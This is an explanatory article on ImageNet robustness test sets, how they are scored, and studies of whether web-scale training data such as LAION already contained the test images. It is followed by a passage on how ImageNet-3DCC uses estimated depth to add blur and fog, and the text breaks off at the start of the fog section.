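# Rendered, edited and diffusion-generated test sets for the robustness of ImageNet classifiers

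## What does an ImageNet robustness test set measure?

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that has been the standard benchmark since 2010 for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. An ImageNet robustness test set contains pictures of the same kinds of object under changed conditions, for example in fog, as a pencil sketch, or from an unusual angle. Researchers compare a classifier's accuracy on the two sets. The older robustness sets consist of pictures that people found on the web, took with a camera, or degraded with simple image-processing programs. Since about 2022, research groups have increasingly made the pictures by rendering 3D models, editing photographs with image generators, or generating whole scenes from a line of text.

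### The task and the shift

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of an annual competition built ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet that most of this work uses. They took photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online workers check them against a fixed list of 1,000 categories, so that every photograph has exactly one label. Researchers train a classifier on about 1.2 million of these photographs and test it on 50,000 others, called the validation set. They report its top-1 accuracy, which is the percentage of photographs for which the classifier's highest-scoring category matches the label. Top-1 error is 100% minus top-1 accuracy.

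ImageNet's training and validation photographs come from the same process, so they share the same regularities. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of turtles. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can tell them apart by the background and ignore the shell and feet. Validation accuracy doesn't reveal this shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the validation photographs. Testing under a distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the training and test images, can reveal it. A robustness test set changes some nuisances, which are properties such as background, texture, lighting and weather that should not affect the label, and keeps the label the same. Test images of a kind absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution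 (OOD).

All this assumes that a person can still name the object. If the fog hides the dog completely, a falling score measures fog.

### The older test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by using programs to degrade the validation photographs. Each program applies one corruption, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, fog or JPEG compression, at five severities. The 15 corruptions produce 75 degraded copies of every photograph.

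ImageNetV2 consists of 10,000 new, undegraded photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues gathered them for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original collection procedure, including the Flickr source, the upload period and the workers' instructions. Ideally accuracy would have stayed the same, but it fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder photographs, since accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level when they admitted only the easiest candidates. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later reanalysis found statistical biases in how the set was built and put the corrected drop at only 3.6%. So even a test set meant to repeat the original depends heavily on how people picked the images.

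Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose the images in ImageNet-A to be hard. They downloaded photographs for 200 of the ImageNet categories, removed those that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly, and kept 7,500 clear photographs from the rest. They estimate that their graduate students recognise about 90% of these. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classifies around 2% correctly. A model whose mistakes decide which images enter a test set is called a surrogate model, and the choice of surrogate affects how other networks score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with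 at least eight on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A therefore partly measures how much a network differs from ResNet-50.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test classifiers on renditions of objects instead of ordinary photographs. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to accept only photographs. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions in 200 categories. ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of them, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs in the same categories. Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each category name and cleaning the results by hand, which gave 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 per category. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classifies 12% of them correctly, compared with 56.5% of the validation photographs.

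For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random. The set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. The paper reports a 40–45% drop in performance on the overlap. Random assignment breaks the link between object and setting that the turtle classifier relies on. According to *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020), the set is still biased towards indoor objects that many people own and can move.

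### Mean corruption error

Fog often hides an object where a change of brightness leaves it plain, so raw errors on different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the classifier's top-1 error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $A_{s,c}$ AlexNet's error on the same images. The corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{E_{1,c}+E_{2,c}+E_{3,c}+E_{4,c}+E_{5,c}}{A_{1,c}+A_{2,c}+A_{3,c}+A_{4,c}+A_{5,c}}$$

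and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of $CE_c$ over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. Here is a case with two corruptions instead of 15. All the numbers are invented.

| Top-1 error, % (invented) | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, fog | 24 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 245 |
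| AlexNet, fog | 44 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Classifier, brightness | 24 | 25 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 35 | 150 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 44 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 53 | 55 | 250 |

The corruption error is 245/350 = 70% for fog and 150/250 = 60% for brightness, so the mCE is 65%. The classifier does better than AlexNet on this measure largely because it already made far fewer mistakes on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define relative mCE, which subtracts each classifier's clean error from its corruption errors before dividing. Fog then gives (245 − 120)/(350 − 220) = 96%, brightness gives (150 − 120)/(250 − 220) = 100%, and the relative mCE is 98%. The invented classifier makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean and corrupted images alike, but corruption raises its error by about as much.

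ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100. But on the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness changed negligibly between the two networks and, if anything, declined.

### Effective robustness

Ordinary accuracy gets mixed up with robustness on every shifted test set, not only on corruptions. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one; the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model wins on the shifted set by a point, although it lost 14 points on the way and the first lost five. Their remedy is to ask how a model compares with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

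$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy typical of models with standard accuracy $x$. To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues plotted 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special measure for robustness, and fitted a line. The points lie very close to it, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. A model's effective robustness $\rho$ is its height above the line.

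Recht and colleagues fitted this line for ImageNetV2: shifted accuracy = 1.11 × ordinary accuracy − 20.2 points. Two invented models show how effective robustness is calculated from it. Model P scores 80% on ImageNet and 74% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 68.6% on ImageNetV2, so P has an effective robustness of 5.4 points. Model Q scores 85% and 74.5%. The line predicts 74.15%, so Q has an effective robustness of only 0.35 points, although it is more accurate than P on ImageNetV2.

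A straight line fit to raw percentages is inaccurate near the ends of the scale, and this one predicts negative accuracies for any model below about 18% on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues fit their line after replacing each accuracy $p$ with $\log(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%.

A high $\rho$ also does not guarantee a useful model. Adversarially trained networks learn from images with small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. Taori and colleagues found that these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

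In a study of 204 models, most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on unaltered photographs. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but even their gains were inconsistent. A network trained on 300 million images at Google had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. Models that learned from captions later showed much larger gains.

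### CLIP and LAION

An ordinary ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, one per category. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead consists of two networks without category outputs. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. During training, CLIP computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a large batch of captioned images, as the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of all the others. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP with batches of 33,600 pairs, so each image had one right caption among 33,600.

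To classify a photograph with CLIP, a researcher writes a short text for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, such as "a photo of a teapot", embeds the texts and the photograph, and picks the category whose text is most similar to the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories. The researcher can change the list of categories without retraining, but the wording of the texts affects the score.

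OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images. LAION, a non-profit organisation, published datasets of links to web images with their captions, first LAION-400M and later LAION-5B, whose English part is LAION-2B. Some links stop working, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues could obtain only 377 million of the 400 million images. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, was trained on this data. Vision models trained on hundreds of millions of scraped images or more are called web-scale models.

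Models trained on LAION complicate the term "out-of-distribution". Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, because the annotators excluded them. LAION includes sketches and even near-duplicates of some test images, which differ from them only by a small crop or shift. The trend line $\beta$ has the same problem, since it describes networks trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that CLIP trained on LAION-400M beats such networks on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R but does worse on the ordinary validation set. The formula therefore gives CLIP high effective robustness, but it cannot separate skill at handling unfamiliar images from having trained on similar ones.

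### How a text-guided diffusion model makes an image

Web-scale data also trained the generators behind many newer test sets. A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. In training, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The mixture depends on the step number $t$, with $a_t$ close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image, the step number and the image's caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a fraction of the noise the network predicts, typically over tens of steps. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same text. Starting from a partly noised photograph gives an edited version that keeps much of the original layout.

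The text steers every step. In several generators CLIP's own text network encodes it. Most samplers also make the network predict the noise twice, once with the text and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{with}} - \varepsilon_{\text{without}})$$

A guidance weight $w$ above 1 makes generated pictures match the text more closely, but it reduces their variety and sometimes makes them look less natural. Even with guidance, a picture generated from "a teapot on a beach" gets the label "teapot" from the text, though the teapot may be malformed or missing. Stable Diffusion, the open generator that many researchers use, was trained on LAION images, so it shares a source of training data with many of the classifiers under test.

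### Real photographs against computed ones

Collecting real pictures is slow. For the dragonfly category of ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, a second automatic pass left 1,452, and from those they chose 80 by hand. Graduate students spent several months on this kind of work. Found pictures also differ from ImageNet in many ways. A sketch lacks colour, texture and usually a background, so a low score on ImageNet-Sketch does not show which difference caused it. ObjectNet shows that real photographs can be taken under controlled conditions, but Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) object in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* that the method takes significant manual effort and does not extend to other datasets.

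A program can easily change one nuisance factor by a chosen amount in any photograph, but the result is less realistic. Kar and colleagues point out that the motion blur in ImageNet-C smears the whole frame equally, whereas a real moving camera blurs distant things less. Their ImageNet-3DCC uses estimated depth to correct this. Renderers and generators can also control pose and background, but Kar and colleagues worry that results from 3D simulators may not carry over to real scenes. Unlike a failure on a photograph, a classifier's failure on a computed image may be caused by something no camera would record, rather than by a weakness that would also appear in the real world.

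## Had web-scale models already seen the older test sets?

By 2025 the best vision models had reached very high accuracy on several of the older robustness sets. Researchers have searched the training data for similar pictures and retrained CLIP on filtered versions of the data to find out how much those pictures raised these scores.

### Scores from 2021 to 2025

The table starts with ViT-B/32, a small version of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP. Its scores come from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The other rows cover two models that Meta released in 2025. Their zero-shot scores come from *Perception Encoder* (2025) and their linear-probe scores from *DINOv3* (2025).

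| Top-1 accuracy, % | Method | Validation | V2 | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | zero-shot | 63.4 | 56.0 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 44.1 |
| Perception Encoder B | zero-shot | 78.4 | 71.7 | 62.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| Perception Encoder G | zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 88.2 |
| Perception Encoder G | linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
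| DINOv3 7B | linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |

Perception Encoder learned by matching images with captions, as CLIP did, so it can classify a picture zero-shot by comparing it with class names. DINOv3 learned from images alone and cannot make that comparison, so researchers score it with a linear probe, a single layer trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs on top of the frozen network. Zero-shot and linear-probe scores should not be mixed, because they can differ by several points for the same network. For Perception Encoder G, the probe scores 3.9 points higher than zero-shot classification on the validation set but 4.6 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch.

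Perception Encoder B has about as many parameters in its image network as ViT-B/32 (roughly 90 million), so these two rows show the progress at a fixed size. Accuracy doubled on ImageNet-A and rose by 28 points on ObjectNet. But Perception Encoder used 5.4 billion image-caption pairs, against CLIP's 400 million, and the small network was then trained to imitate one about twenty times its size.

Models have little room for improvement on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The 92.6% score on ImageNet-A is above the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. ObjectNet leaves more room than its usual score indicates, because that score covers only the 113 categories that overlap with ImageNet. On all 313 categories, Perception Encoder G falls from 88.2% to 79.0%. The 113-category score also understates differences between models. InternVL-C, an older model, trails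 Perception Encoder G by 7.6 points on the 113 categories and by 11.8 on the full set.

Scores on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch have stalled at lower levels. Linear probes of three 2025 models, Perception Encoder, DINOv3 and Google's SigLIP 2, all score between 81.4% and 81.6% on V2 and between 71.3% and 71.9% on Sketch. Since these models were trained so differently, their similar scores may be partly due to limits in the test sets.

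### How far label errors limit the top score

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured that limit for the ordinary validation set by having people and language models relabel the photographs together. They judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one ImageNet category, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the categories.

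If the 12% is right, a classifier that named every object correctly would score at most about 88% on the original labels, and less if it sometimes named the "other" object in a photograph with several. But the best linear probes score 89.3%, which they can only reach by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. That's plausible, because the probe learns from training photographs labelled by the same process and can pick up the annotators' habits along with the categories. The effect of the new labels fits this explanation, since they raise the accuracy of supervised models by at most 1.2% but that of multimodal language models (chatbots that accept images) by 5 to 6%.

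The exact error rate is less certain than these figures suggest. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews earlier audits, one of which put the label error at about 20%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares two relabellings of ImageNet that disagree on 14% of the images. So a half-point difference between two models near 89% is probably not meaningful.

Volkov and colleagues find that the problems carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet. Sets like ImageNet-A, which consist of pictures that some model got wrong, are a particular worry because those pictures can be either hard or mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that strict screens of this kind behave much like detectors of label errors. Hendrycks and colleagues picked the final ImageNet-A images by hand, which should have removed most of the mislabeled ones. Perception Encoder G agrees with 92.6%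 of the labels, so at most about 7% can contradict what it recognises, and label errors can't have lowered ImageNet-A scores by much.

### Searching LAION for the test images

A training set can overlap with a test set by containing exact copies of the test images, perhaps cropped; close neighbours, such as another sketch of the same kind of teapot; or images in the same general style, such as sketches of any subject. The 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues dealt with copies and close neighbours of images in the validation set, V2, A, R, Sketch and ObjectNet.

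To measure how alike two pictures are, they embedded both with the image half of a CLIP model, ViT-B/16+, and took the cosine as the similarity $s$. Pictures with similar content in a similar style come out close to 1. For a test image $t_i$ and a training set $D$, the nearest-neighbour similarity is that of the most similar training image:

$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t_i, x)$$

They call a training image a near-duplicate of a test image if the distance between the two in this space is less than 0.05. If distance here means one minus the cosine similarity, as is usual in such searches, that means a similarity above 0.95. The counts below are theirs, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

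| Test set | Images | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.67%) | 70 (0.14%) |
| Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| R | 30,000 | 104 (0.35%) | 297 (0.99%) |
| A | 7,500 | 10 (0.13%) | 5 (0.07%) |
| V2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.10%) | 24 (0.24%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

LAION contains about 86 times as many copies of ImageNet-Sketch images as ImageNet's training set does. Neither contains copies of ObjectNet images, which makes sense because ObjectNet's photographs were newly taken. ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of ImageNet's validation images, so the older classifiers had also been exposed to some of the set used to rank them.

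The copies alone can't explain CLIP's score on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped the sketches by similarity to their nearest training image and found that a CLIP trained on LAION classified 35% correctly where that image was very different (similarity 0.38) and up to 69% where it was nearly identical. If accuracy on the 3.1% of sketches that were duplicated fell from 69% to 35% without their copies, the overall score would drop by about one point (0.031 × 34).

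The rise from 35% to 69% is harder to interpret. A sketch of a teapot seen from the side probably resembles many images on the web, and it is also easy to recognise, so similarity and accuracy could be correlated without one causing the other. To test whether similarity affects accuracy, the group deleted training images and retrained CLIP from scratch. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicate images. Removing the near-duplicates had halved the data and lowered accuracy on the validation set by less than a point. They then deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with those most similar to a test set, starting with the least similar, or choosing at random. Deleting the most similar images first lowered accuracy on the test set much faster than deleting at random. Deleting the least similar first hardly affected accuracy until about 100 million images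 remained.

One objection is that the similar images might be better in general, with clear objects and good captions, so that deleting them would harm a model on any task. The group checked this on the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, which look nothing like ImageNet. In several cases, deleting the images most similar to ImageNet's test sets raised accuracy on the digits.

### Pruning LAION to match ImageNet

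Deleting 50 million images is a blunt way to ask whether close neighbours explain CLIP's lead over classifiers trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore devised a rule that deletes far fewer. ImageNet's training set also has a nearest neighbour for every test image, which is usually not very near. The list of these similarities, one per test image, is what they call the similarity gap. Their rule deletes a LAION image $x$ if, for at least one test image $t_i$,

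$$s(t_i, x) > s_i(\text{ImageNet})$$

so that nothing left in LAION is closer to any test image than ImageNet's own closest picture.

An invented example has two test sketches, one of a teapot and one of an owl. The limits are each sketch's similarity to its nearest ImageNet picture, 0.60 for the teapot and 0.75 for the owl.

| LAION image (invented) | Similarity to the teapot (limit 0.60) | Similarity to the owl (limit 0.75) | Decision |
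|---|---|---|---|
| The same teapot sketch, cropped | 0.97 | 0.30 | delete |
| A different teapot sketch | 0.70 | 0.33 | delete |
| An owl sketch | 0.35 | 0.72 | keep |
| A kettle sketch | 0.58 | 0.31 | keep |
| A teapot photograph | 0.52 | 0.20 | keep |

Each test image has its own similarity limit, so pruning keeps the owl sketch at 0.72 but removes a teapot sketch at 0.70. The kettle sketch also stays. After pruning, the model still trains on sketches, but not on any that resemble the test images more than ImageNet does.

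The group captioned each of ImageNet's training photographs "a photo of a" and its class name, and added them to LAION-200M so that every test image's nearest permitted neighbour was present. They then pruned the combined set once for each test set and trained a new ViT-B/32 on each pruned version.

| Test set | LAION images deleted | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 8.34 million | 50.21 | 44.78 |
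| R | 5.74 million | 72.90 | 69.48 |
| A | 0.14 million | 23.33 | 22.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 43.99 | 43.73 |
| V2 | 0.27 million | 59.70 | 59.84 |
| Validation | 0.38 million | 68.66 | 68.62 |

Only Sketch and R lose anything worth mentioning. They are also the only sets for which LAION had millions of closer images than ImageNet.

The accuracy CLIP loses on Sketch after pruning is small compared with its lead over networks trained on ImageNet alone. The pruned model scores 68.34% on the validation set, where the trend line for those networks predicts roughly 14% on Sketch. It gets 44.78%, about 30 points more. The lead was about 36 points before pruning, so the 8.3 million closest images account for some 15% of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images is not the main cause of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP uses the scale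 and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

That conclusion calls for caution because the similarity measure is itself a CLIP model, and the group concedes that it can't guarantee to have found every similar image. A check with a larger CLIP model gave much the same nearest-neighbour similarities (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test set), but it would not reveal a blind spot that both models share.

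A bigger problem is that the rule equalises only the single nearest neighbour and ignores how many images sit just below the limit. For ImageNet-Sketch, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted 8.9 million images within a tenth of the limit in the pruned LAION set, compared with 131,087 in ImageNet's training set, so the pruned model could still learn from millions of drawings.

### Removing a whole style

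The group had pointed out this gap in 2023. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the rule removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats. They did not try to remove all sketches because they doubted that anyone could define the category precisely enough to decide, for example, whether it includes a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug in an ordinary photograph.

A year later, several of the same researchers did try to remove styles from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination (copies of particular test images in the training data) from domain contamination (other images in the same style). To remove a style, the researchers had to recognise it in 200 million pictures. One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, judging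 by texture. Pictures that keep the fine texture of real surfaces count as natural, even if they are blurry or grainy. LAION contains such pictures, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C are not entirely new to web-scale models. Pictures with flat or simplified texture count as renditions, and collages and other mixtures count as ambiguous. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the first labels on 93%.

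They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set them strictly enough that 98% of the images they accepted in a validation sample were correctly classified. At these settings, the classifiers label 57 million images in LAION-200M as natural and 16 million as renditions, and put the remaining 64% in neither group. They also find that the set the group pruned in 2023 against all six test sets at once still consists of at least 6.4% renditions, or more than 11 million images, compared with 0.4% for ImageNet's training set.

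For the main experiment, they trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION-Natural, their set of 57 million natural images. They trained one comparison model on the same number of random images from LAION-200M, and another on LAION-Natural with 13 million of its images replaced by renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, which turned out to be mixed. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they checked by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

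| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural test images, % | Accuracy on renditions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The natural column averages results on the validation set, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet. DomainNet covers about 345 kinds of object in several styles. The rendition column averages results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles.

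A model trained only on natural images is about as accurate on natural images as one trained on equally many random images, which include renditions. On most rendition sets, however, it reaches only around 0.4 times the other model's accuracy. That ratio stays about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million.

The 2023 experiment still supports its narrower finding that copies and close neighbours account for only a few points. But the 30 points that remained are no longer evidence that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data, because the pruned training set was full of that style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in 2024 that the new result directly challenges their earlier paper. Measured by effective robustness on Sketch and R, the models trained only on natural images fall much of the way back towards the line for ImageNet classifiers. They still do somewhat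 better than that line predicts, so a little of the ability carries over from photographs to drawings.

The filter in the 2024 experiment is imperfect. On a held-out sample of LAION images, 95% of those that the natural-image classifier accepted were natural, which would leave nearly three million other pictures in LAION-Natural. Any drawings among them would have raised the 17.8%, so this error doesn't weaken the conclusion. The experiment also did not control which objects appear in the natural images and which in the renditions, so the 13 million renditions may have added some categories that were rare before. This probably explains little, because accuracy on natural images would then have risen too, and it fell slightly.

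Scale is the more serious limitation, because these are small models with accuracies around 40%, and Perception Encoder's training set is almost a hundred times as large as theirs. The group argues that the result should hold for bigger sets because the ratio stayed steady over a fourteenfold range. That is decent evidence, but it doesn't settle what happens at billions of images. Nobody seems likely to find out soon by the same method, since LAION-200M has only 16 million clear renditions, which limits how large a controlled mixture can be.

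By contrast, the evidence suggests that web-scale models had seen few of the images in the sets of ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A, V2 and ObjectNet have few or no near-duplicates in LAION, removing similar images from the training data changed accuracy by less than half a point, and the 2024 models show similar effective robustness on these sets whichever part of LAION they trained on. Nor can these sets be treated as an unseen style, because LAION is full of photographs and no one has defined what would make ImageNet-A photographs a separate style. The large gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet since 2021 therefore probably reflect better recognition. However, the near-duplicate counts are for LAION-400M, and a scrape of 5.4 billion images is more likely to contain copies.

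DINOv3 offers some further support. It had no captions to connect a test image with its label, and a linear probe on it still gets 86.9% on ImageNet-A. (A copy without a label could still help a network form useful features, so this is weaker evidence than it may look.)

### Keeping test images out of training data

Builders of training sets now often search for test images themselves, but it is hard to decide what counts as a leak. *FineVision* (2025) describes an open collection for training vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Its builders embedded every image from 66 public test sets with a copy-detection network and flagged each training image whose similarity to a test image passed a threshold. They studied how removing the flagged images affects scores, but released the collection unfiltered because high similarity does not prove a leak. They also published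 the test-set embeddings so that others can do their own filtering.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline with a stricter definition of overlap. It normally deletes a training example only if both its image and its text match a test item. Matching images alone would remove useful examples that pair the same picture with a different question, and matching text alone would flag thousands of unrelated charts that share the question "What is the title of this chart?" For test sets without usable text, the pipeline compares only images and requires a similarity of at least 0.995.

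The same consideration applies to CLIP, where the caption takes the place of the question and answer. A copy of a test sketch captioned "teapot" reveals the label, while one captioned with a stock-photo number reveals much less. The near-duplicate counts for LAION are based on images alone, so they don't distinguish these cases.

The choice of embedding can greatly change how much overlap an audit finds. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 19.8% of the images in one medical test set had an extremely close neighbour in a public collection of figures from medical papers. With a different embedding network, the share was 4.2%. The auditors looked at every flagged image and found no exact copies, only scans of the same body part from the same angle in different patients.

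Filtering also cannot undo exposure from an earlier training stage. The pipeline in *20/20 Vision Language Models* cannot remove what the underlying language model had already memorised, and a classifier fine-tuned from CLIP on clean photographs likewise starts with whatever CLIP learned from LAION.

Some selection methods even make training images more similar to test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that other researchers have used CLIP similarity to pick ImageNet-like images from a large pool. They tried an extreme version, keeping the 100 million images in LAION-200M that were closest to the six test sets. A CLIP model trained on these averaged 50.7% over the six sets, almost the same as one trained on all of LAION-400M (51.1%). A model trained on the same number of images, chosen without regard to the test sets, averaged 43.7%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues offer their selection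 only as a research tool and advise against treating it as a substitute for methods that don't use the test sets.

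## How does ImageNet-3DCC use depth to corrupt a photograph?

ImageNet-3DCC, like ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet's validation photographs degraded by programs at five severities. Unlike ImageNet-C's programs, most of these first estimate how far each part of the scene is from the camera, then change the picture according to those distances.

Besides the uniform motion blur, Kar and colleagues objected to other corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C that ignore distance. Its defocus blur softens the whole frame evenly, whereas a camera that misses its subject usually has something else in focus. Its fog covers a nearby fence as thickly as the hills behind it. A classifier may therefore do better or worse in real fog than on these foggy pictures.

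Kar and colleagues created 3DCC, a general set of 20 corruptions, and used it mostly to test networks that predict the shape of surfaces in a scene. ImageNet-3DCC, which they released in May 2022, uses some of these corruptions to test object recognition.

### Estimating depth from one photograph

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. 3D scans of rooms can supply one, but ImageNet photographs come without depth maps, so Kar and colleagues estimate them with MiDaS, a neural network that predicts a depth map from a single photograph. Their poster summarising the work instead cites Omnidata, a later project, for the depth estimator used in the ImageNet version. The difference matters a little because their published check of estimated depth used MiDaS.

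Absolute distances cannot be determined from one photograph, because a dolls' house seen from close up can look the same as a real house seen from across the street. MiDaS therefore predicts relative depth, which places a teapot in front of a wall without giving its distance in metres. A program that needs distances has to choose a scale, so a close-up of a beetle can receive fog as thick as the fog added to a view of a mountain.

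### Focus blur and motion blur

To add focus blur, the program splits the scene into layers by depth and picks a region to keep sharp. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, then recombines the layers, blending them where they meet. The "near focus" corruption keeps the front of the scene sharp, and "far focus" keeps the back sharp.

The optics of a simple lens show why distance matters so much here. If the lens is focused at distance $d_f$, a point at distance $d$ spreads into a disc whose width is proportional to

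$$\left|\frac{1}{d_f}-\frac{1}{d}\right|$$

With the focus at 2 metres, this is 0.25 for a wall at 4 metres, 0.49 for a hill at 100 metres and 0.5 for a cup at 1 metre. The cup is only a metre from the focal distance, but it blurs about as much as the hill.

The program cannot sharpen a region that is already blurred. Many photographs of animals have a blurred background, so their "far focus" versions are blurred everywhere, whereas a real camera focused on the background would have recorded it sharply. These images are closer to the uniform blur that the method was meant to replace.

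Motion blur requires a moving camera, so the program has to invent one. It converts the photograph into a point cloud, in which every pixel becomes a coloured point at its estimated distance. It then defines a short camera path, renders the points from several positions along it, and combines the views into a single blurred picture. When a camera moves sideways by a distance $T$, a point at depth $d$ shifts in the image by about

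$$\frac{f\,T}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. For a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a movement of 1 centimetre, something 1 metre away shifts by 10 pixels and something 10 metres away by one pixel. Kar and colleagues make one version in which the camera moves mainly across the scene and another in which it moves mainly forwards or backwards.

Moving the camera also exposes surfaces that the original photograph did not show, such as the strip of wall behind a person's shoulder. The point cloud has holes there, and an inpainting network fills them with plausible content that is neither taken from the photograph nor computed from optics.

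Three more corruptions imitate damaged video. The program makes a short clip from the photograph using the same simulated camera movement, compresses the clip or adds transmission errors, and keeps one frame.

### Fog, worked for a near and a far object

For fog, Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model:

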